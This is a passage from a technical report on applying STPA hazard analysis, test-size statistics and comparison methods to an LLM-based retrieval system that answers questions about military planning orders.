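Kaur uses the losses from the two possible mistakes to calculate how much evidence a release requires. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of questions and an acceptable one on 0.5%, and the staff considers both equally likely before the test. If releasing an unsafe system causes 100 times as much loss as an unnecessary delay, the staff should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. That takes 915 questions without a failure. This is more than the rule of three requires because the test has to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. An acceptable system would also often fail a test of this size. If both failure rates were ten times lower, the test would need 9,204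 questions.

In practice, some answers will be wrong, and the developer needs rules for more than a perfect result. One possibility is to pass the system if the 95% upper bound is below the limit, fail it if the 95% lower bound is above the limit, and call anything else undecided. For a limit of 1% and a test of 1,000 critical questions, the rules are:

| Wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Pass |
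| 5–15 | Undecided |
| 16 or more | Fail |

The developer should also work out how often a good system would pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only about 44% of the time. With 3,000 questions, it could make up to 20 errors and still pass, which it would do about 92% of the time. A larger test therefore makes the staff less likely to reject a good system or accept a bad one.

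An undecided result doesn't show that the system is safe enough, so the staff shouldn't release it for critical questions on that basis. They can instead allow the system only for questions that aren't critical, require a second person to check every critical answer, or run another test with new questions.

Two chances to pass make a false pass more likely, so if the staff wants the option of a second test, it should plan for one from the start. A simple solution is to allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass in each test instead of 5% in a single test. A test without failures then needs about 370 questions instead of 300 to support a 1% limit on the failure rate.

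The decision also has to cover each serious behaviour separately. A system that shows the intelligence annex to the wrong officer should fail, no matter how few bad decisions it causes or how well it scores on a metric that penalises wrong answers.

### Is the estimate false precision?

One objection to the estimate of 20 bad decisions is that it looks exact but rests on rough guesses. The error rate comes from a test, the share of critical questions from somebody's judgement, and the share of unnoticed errors from an exercise in which planners knew they were being watched. Suppose the staff can say only that 10% to 30% of questions are critical, the system gets 1% to 6% of those wrong, and planners miss 30% to 70% of the errors. The estimate then ranges from three to 126 bad decisions a month.

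The objection to a single figure is correct, and the developer should report the range instead. But the staff still has to decide whether to use the system, and a wide range may be enough for that. Even the lowest estimate is too high if the staff can accept only one bad decision a month, and even the highest is low enough if it can accept 200. If the limit lies inside the range, the developer can use the calculation to choose what to measure next. Here that is the error rate on critical questions, because its highest value is six times its lowest, compared with about three times and a little over twice for the other two factors.

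Kaur replies similarly to the broader claim that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The assumed failure rates in that analysis are uncertain, and Kaur doesn't defend the exact percentages. But across the plausible values, common benchmarks are still large enough for failures of 1 in 100 and far too small for failures of 1 in 10,000.

The staff can also check the product directly. An estimate of 20 bad decisions in 2,000 critical questions means that 1% of those questions lead to a wrong answer that nobody notices. If someone who knows the order reviews a random sample of 300 critical questions after planners have used the answers, they should find about three such cases. Finding 12 would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low, whichever factor is wrong.

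Neither method works for very rare and very severe losses. If the staff could accept no more than one wrong boundary per million questions that leads one unit to fire on another, it would need about three million clean tests. Kaur recommends stating that clean tests can't certify safety in such a case and relying on other evidence. For the planning system, that could mean blocking questions about boundaries and sending planners to the official map.

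## How complete and reliable is the mapping?

The choice of metrics for the planning system depends on 17 behaviours that Schulker presented in a fifteen-minute talk. If a behaviour is missing from the list, nobody looks for a metric to cover it, and good results on the other metrics won't reveal the gap. A second team might list different behaviours or mark different cells in the table, so the choice of metrics would depend on who did the analysis.

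### An exercise with attackers and defenders

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute that gives some idea of how much an analysis can miss. The system was a swarm of drones that watched the perimeter of a base, with one human operator. A team of defenders used STPA-Sec, the security variant of STPA, to anticipate attacks and choose protections. A team of attackers with incomplete knowledge of the system planned attacks using a modified version of the same method.

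| The attackers' 21 ideas | Number |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 |
| Not on the defenders' list | 11 |
| Successful | 3 |
| Partly successful | 7 |
| Unsuccessful | 11 |

The defenders therefore missed about half of the ideas. They also missed one hazard on the attackers' list, a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, and the defenders did anticipate the other ten ideas. But a table that a developer has filled in only once may not cover every serious case.

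The exact share of attacks that the defenders missed means little, because even if the 21 ideas were a random sample of possible attacks, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 72%. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 missed attacks were among the ten that worked at least partly. The success counts are also partly judgements, since one attack's recorded outcome was that it needed practical testing. Both teams used versions of STPA, so the exercise couldn't reveal attacks that the method leads everyone to overlook, or show whether another method would have done better.

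The two teams agreed much more on losses and hazards. Both listed the same four losses, and most of their hazards matched. Walsh and colleagues explain that hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system. Two teams analysing the planning system would probably both list a wrong answer as a hazard, but one of them might never think of an amendment that reads only "replace four with six".

### Causes outside the table

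Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps worked on all three with a few adaptations. The researchers found three types of unsafe control action: a controller malfunctions, someone makes a poor design decision or misuses the system, or teams fail to coordinate or misunderstand one another.

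Schulker's list has almost nothing of the last two types. It covers what the software does and whether a person oversees it, but not what the developers do. An analysis that included the developers might add these rows:

- The maintainers do not load an amendment when headquarters has issued one.
- The developers release a new prompt when nobody has repeated the tests.

The three cases show that STPA can be used on AI systems, but they don't show how much it misses. The lead author did each analysis and checked it against the literature and with experts. The co-authors reviewed the analyses, but no separate team repeated the work. Rismani and colleagues say that their loss scenarios are not exhaustive, that analysts' values affect the result, and that the method takes expertise and time. They add that a diagram of control and feedback poorly captures some human relationships, such as shared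 decisions and social influence. For example, an officer on a planning staff may accept "four hours" because a colonel has already repeated it in a briefing.

A table of unsafe actions also leaves out cases in which the action was right but didn't work. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed a system at the Aerospace Corporation that reads managers' weekly reports and looks for risks shared by several customers. They found 69 loss scenarios linked to unsafe control actions and 86 that were not. (The parts they list for the first group add up to 83, but the second group is larger either way.)

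The 86 scenarios include control actions that nobody carries out, or that someone carries out badly. In the planning case, the system might answer "six hours" and the planner might order the column to arrive at six, but the order might never reach the column. None of the table's 17 rows covers this, which is a reason to keep a second list for cases where a right answer still ends in a loss. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the analysts split them, so it doesn't show that most of the risk lies outside the table.

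### Would two teams draw the same table?

Analysts who follow the same method often divide a problem differently. In the drone exercise, the defenders listed false alarms and missed intruders as two hazards, while the attackers listed one hazard for inaccurate mission data. Of the four losses, the defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. This isn't surprising, since attackers and defenders have different goals, but two groups of stakeholders on a planning staff may also disagree, and the developer uses their ranking to decide what to test first.

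Crombie and Byrne list flawed model logic and malware in an open-source model as hazards, but Leveson and Thomas would call these causes. Such differences make two tables hard to compare even when the analysts have the same dangers in mind.

Researchers have seldom tested whether STPA gives the same results when analysts repeat it. The available results suggest that its reliability is weak to moderate, and not clearly better or worse than that of similar methods.

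Dallat and Salmon tested a related method, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined analyses were much more valid. Experts also found that some apparent false alarms may be real risks. If the same holds for STPA, several people should analyse the planning system separately before comparing results, and they shouldn't delete a behaviour just because only one of them listed it.

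The staff can measure the agreement between two tables, but simple percentages are misleading because most cells are empty. Suppose two teams each mark 15 of the 119 cells in the HELM table, and nine of the marks are in the same cells. They agree on 107 cells, or 90%, although they share only nine of the 21 cells that either team marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

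Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each team had placed its marks at random. With *p*ₒ = 0.90 and *p*ₑ = 0.78, kappa is about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The teams should then discuss the 12 cells they disagree on. They will often find that they understood a metric differently.

Two separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many behaviours both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

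estimated total = (behaviours on list 1 × behaviours on list 2) / (behaviours on both)

If one team lists 17 behaviours, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 17 × 15 / 12, or about 21. The teams have found 20 between them, so about one is missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all behaviours are equally easy to find. But both teams tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

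### What 100 incidents suggest about reusable lists

Past failures can fill some of the gaps. Walsh and Schulker examined 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems. They included only tangible harms and near misses, and found 7 losses and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property. Others included loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits.

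The same losses and hazards recurred across the incidents, and Walsh and Schulker report that they were not specific to AI. The unsafe control actions and their causes may be specific to AI. This suggests that developers can reuse a list of losses and hazards but have to work out the component behaviours for each design. For example, staff could take "the system withholds something a person needs" from an earlier analysis, but they would still have to work out that their own retriever can do this by ranking an amendment eleventh.

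A reusable list also makes the work easier to start. Charnetzki and Pomales found at MITRE that starting from a blank page was slow and gave incomplete results. They built a general model of RAG systems with questions for each scenario. One question is whether the system's data contradict one another, which would prompt a planning staff to check the amendments. Another is whether users might lose the skill that the system replaces. Schulker's list has no row for this hazard, which could leave planners unable to find what they need in an order when the software is down. Charnetzki and Pomales say their model makes the analysis more complete and saves time, but they give no measurements.

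Rismani and colleagues, by contrast, found that losses could not be generalised across AI systems. The choice of cases may partly explain the difference. The artists in their study stood to lose creativity and diversity, which a review of tangible harms would exclude. Incident databases also miss errors that nobody notices or reports. For example, a column that waits two hours at a river because of a wrong answer is unlikely to appear in one. A staff should therefore list its own losses first, then check the published list for any it missed.

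The methods for analysing incidents also need more testing. Walsh and Schulker analysed their case of the biased medical algorithm with CAST, an accident analysis method from the same family as STPA. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues examined CAST and two other methods in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and called for more research to show that such methods work before people rely on them.

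### Failure modes, risk lists and broad testing

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. The analyst goes through the components, lists the ways each one can fail and works out the effects. Two teams can start from the same parts list, so a skipped component is easy to spot. For the planning system, FMEA might add a corrupted search index, a full disk, or a prompt so long that the software cuts off the last passage.

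Most of Schulker's rows would also appear in an FMEA, because they already resemble failure modes in which a component's output is wrong, late or missing. FMEA is more likely to miss the scenario behind a row. When the retriever doesn't return the amendment, every component works as its developer intended, so an analyst looking for faults may find none. An analyst who treats the software as a set of parts may also leave out the lack of human oversight (UCA 16) and answers that are hard to use (UCA 17).

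Ready-made risk lists, by contrast, make it easier to compare systems. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile names 12 risks, including false output, harmful bias, abusive content, weak information security and intellectual property violations. An organisation with 30 AI systems can check each one for the same 12 risks and compare the results, which it can't easily do with 30 separate hazard analyses. A fixed list also reminds stakeholders of harms they forgot. For example, the heading on bias would prompt the planning staff to ask about allied officers who write English as a second language.

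But the profile would help little with the ten rows about late, missing or unusable answers, except where an attack causes them. Its headings are also too broad to test directly. "False output", for example, covers both invented and outdated figures.

In broad testing, the developer runs many benchmarks, lets officers ask whatever they like, and reads the answers for surprises. This can find problems that analysts didn't imagine. For example, it might reveal that the LLM gives local times when the order uses Coordinated Universal Time. Broad testing is a good way to study a component as unpredictable as an LLM, but it can miss rare problems, and it won't find unauthorised access if no tester tries to get in.

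Testers also tend to test whatever is most convenient. Walsh and colleagues cite 2025 research from their institute, which found that red teaming of generative AI focused on the model instead of the system and lacked a connection to real-world harm. Unexpected findings should therefore be traced to a loss as well.

| Method | Might add to the 17 rows | Might drop |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Corrupted index, full disk, prompt cut short | Missing oversight, answers that are hard to use |
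| Ready-made risk list | Biased service, abusive content, copyright violations | Most late, missing and unusable answers |
| Broad testing | Wrong time zone, other unexpected errors | Rare leaks, unauthorised access, missing oversight |

For a system with one purpose, STPA is the best starting point of the four because it links each row to a loss, which shows why the row matters. The developer can then check the rows against the parts list and a published risk list, which might take a day or two, and set aside some testing time for exploration.

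The results of exploration can also help testers decide whether to continue. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures seen (the Good–Turing estimate). If testers have found 60 failures, and six kinds have occurred only once, the next failure has about a one in ten chance of being of a new kind. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only to use that resembles the test.

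### A list without probabilities

Critics of STPA object that it doesn't show how likely any of the rows is. FMEA often does, at least roughly. The analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

This gives the developer an order in which to work, but it can mislead. A wrong unit boundary (10 × 2 × 3) and a misspelt place name (2 × 10 × 3) might both score 60 and get the same priority, although only the first could lead one unit to fire on another. The occurrence rating is also a guess until somebody has tested the software.

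Charnetzki and Pomales address this by adding ratings after the hazard analysis. AI specialists judge how common each hazard is likely to be, and users judge how badly it would affect the mission. The developer can later replace the specialists' estimates with measured rates. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use STPA alone, but it isn't a reason to reject the 17 rows, since a developer needs to know what to count before estimating how often it happens.

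### Open-ended assistants

The planning system suits STPA because it has one task, known users and a particular kind of document. The developer of a general assistant doesn't know whether a question about a bridge comes from an army engineer or a child doing homework, so almost any loss is possible. The trail-recommendation chatbot in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* had a narrow purpose, but the analysis still identified 145 losses.

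For a general assistant, ready-made lists and broad testing are therefore more useful at first. The developer can add a hazard analysis for a few serious uses, such as medical advice, where it can identify who could lose what. An organisation that buys the assistant for one purpose can do its own analysis.

People can also start using a fixed-purpose system for other tasks. Officers may ask the planning system to draft orders or compare two plans, and none of the 17 rows deals with a badly drafted order. The developer can check for this by reading a sample of questions. If 48 of 400 are requests for something other than information from the order, the table was not designed for 12% of the system's use. The staff then has to block those requests or extend the analysis to cover them.

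### Keeping the table up to date

The table describes the system as it was on the day of the analysis. Rismani and colleagues point out that the control diagram helps track changes, because it shows which controllers, actions and feedback a change affects. The table below gives examples for the planning system.

| Change | What could go wrong | UCAs to review first |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM | It guesses more often when passages are missing, or refuses questions about destroying bridges | 8–11 |
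| New embedding model | Stored passages still have vectors from the old model, so comparisons with the question are meaningless | 1–7 |
| New order or amendment | It refers to other documents in an unfamiliar way, or lacks permission labels | 4, 5, 8, 11, 13 |
| New group of users | They ask different questions and have different permissions | 11, 13, 16, 17 |
| Permission to send orders | The software now acts without a planner | All, with a new control diagram |

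*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats a model upgrade as an action that can be unsafe. In the planning system, the row might read "the developers replace the embedding model while the stored passages still have old vectors". The constraint would be that the developers must convert every passage again before anyone uses the new model.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that companies can change the models they host without notice, and recommends recording the model version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the inputs for each run. The planning staff can keep a similar record with the table and ask the same 50 questions every week. If the answers change but the record doesn't, the provider may have changed the model, though some variation between runs is normal.

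The questions and documents can change gradually too. Crombie and Byrne propose monitoring the inputs and results of their system for such drift. For the planning system, the developers could track the share of questions about amended paragraphs.

### Language models as analysts

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) say that completing an analysis, managing it and keeping its parts linked takes engineers a lot of time. They offer a free tool that uses a language model to help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also proposes that language models suggest stakeholders, losses, hazards and controls while engineers make the decisions.

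The proposal has three risks: engineers may rely on the model too much, the analysis may be superficial, and its scope may become unmanageable. The scope can grow quickly. The trail chatbot has 1,159 hazards, which would take almost 39 hours to read at two minutes each. A tired engineer might approve the last few hundred without thinking, which is the same failure of oversight that the planning staff wants to prevent.

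On the available evidence, models cannot yet replace analysts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method by themselves. Both models showed weaknesses. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions better, but a more comprehensive list isn't necessarily more accurate. Newer models may do better.

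The results also depend heavily on the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, models from five companies analysed the same three systems: an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o produced the fewest unsafe control actions, an average of 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most, an average of 183. The tool forced every model to consider all four types of unsafe action, so the gap probably came largely from how many controllers and control actions each model had identified in the previous step.

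The researchers repeated the test with four of the models, and the counts usually varied by no more than 12%. This stability doesn't show that the lists are complete, because a model may miss the same behaviours each time. No safety engineers analysed the systems for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the 183 actions were useful or how many important ones were missing from the 45.

Comparing the lists is also difficult. An earlier version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. When the researchers compared meanings instead of words, the share of matching items rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. A planning staff that compares a model's list with its own should therefore have a person match the rows.

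The safest way to use a model is probably to have the staff write its own list before reading the model's. Otherwise, people may stop looking once they have checked the model's list. The staff should also decide in advance what to do with a suggestion: trace it to a loss and add a row, merge it with an existing row, or record why it doesn't apply. The staff must not give the hosted model the order itself, because doing so would cause the disclosure the analysis is meant to prevent. A description of the components and their actions is enough.
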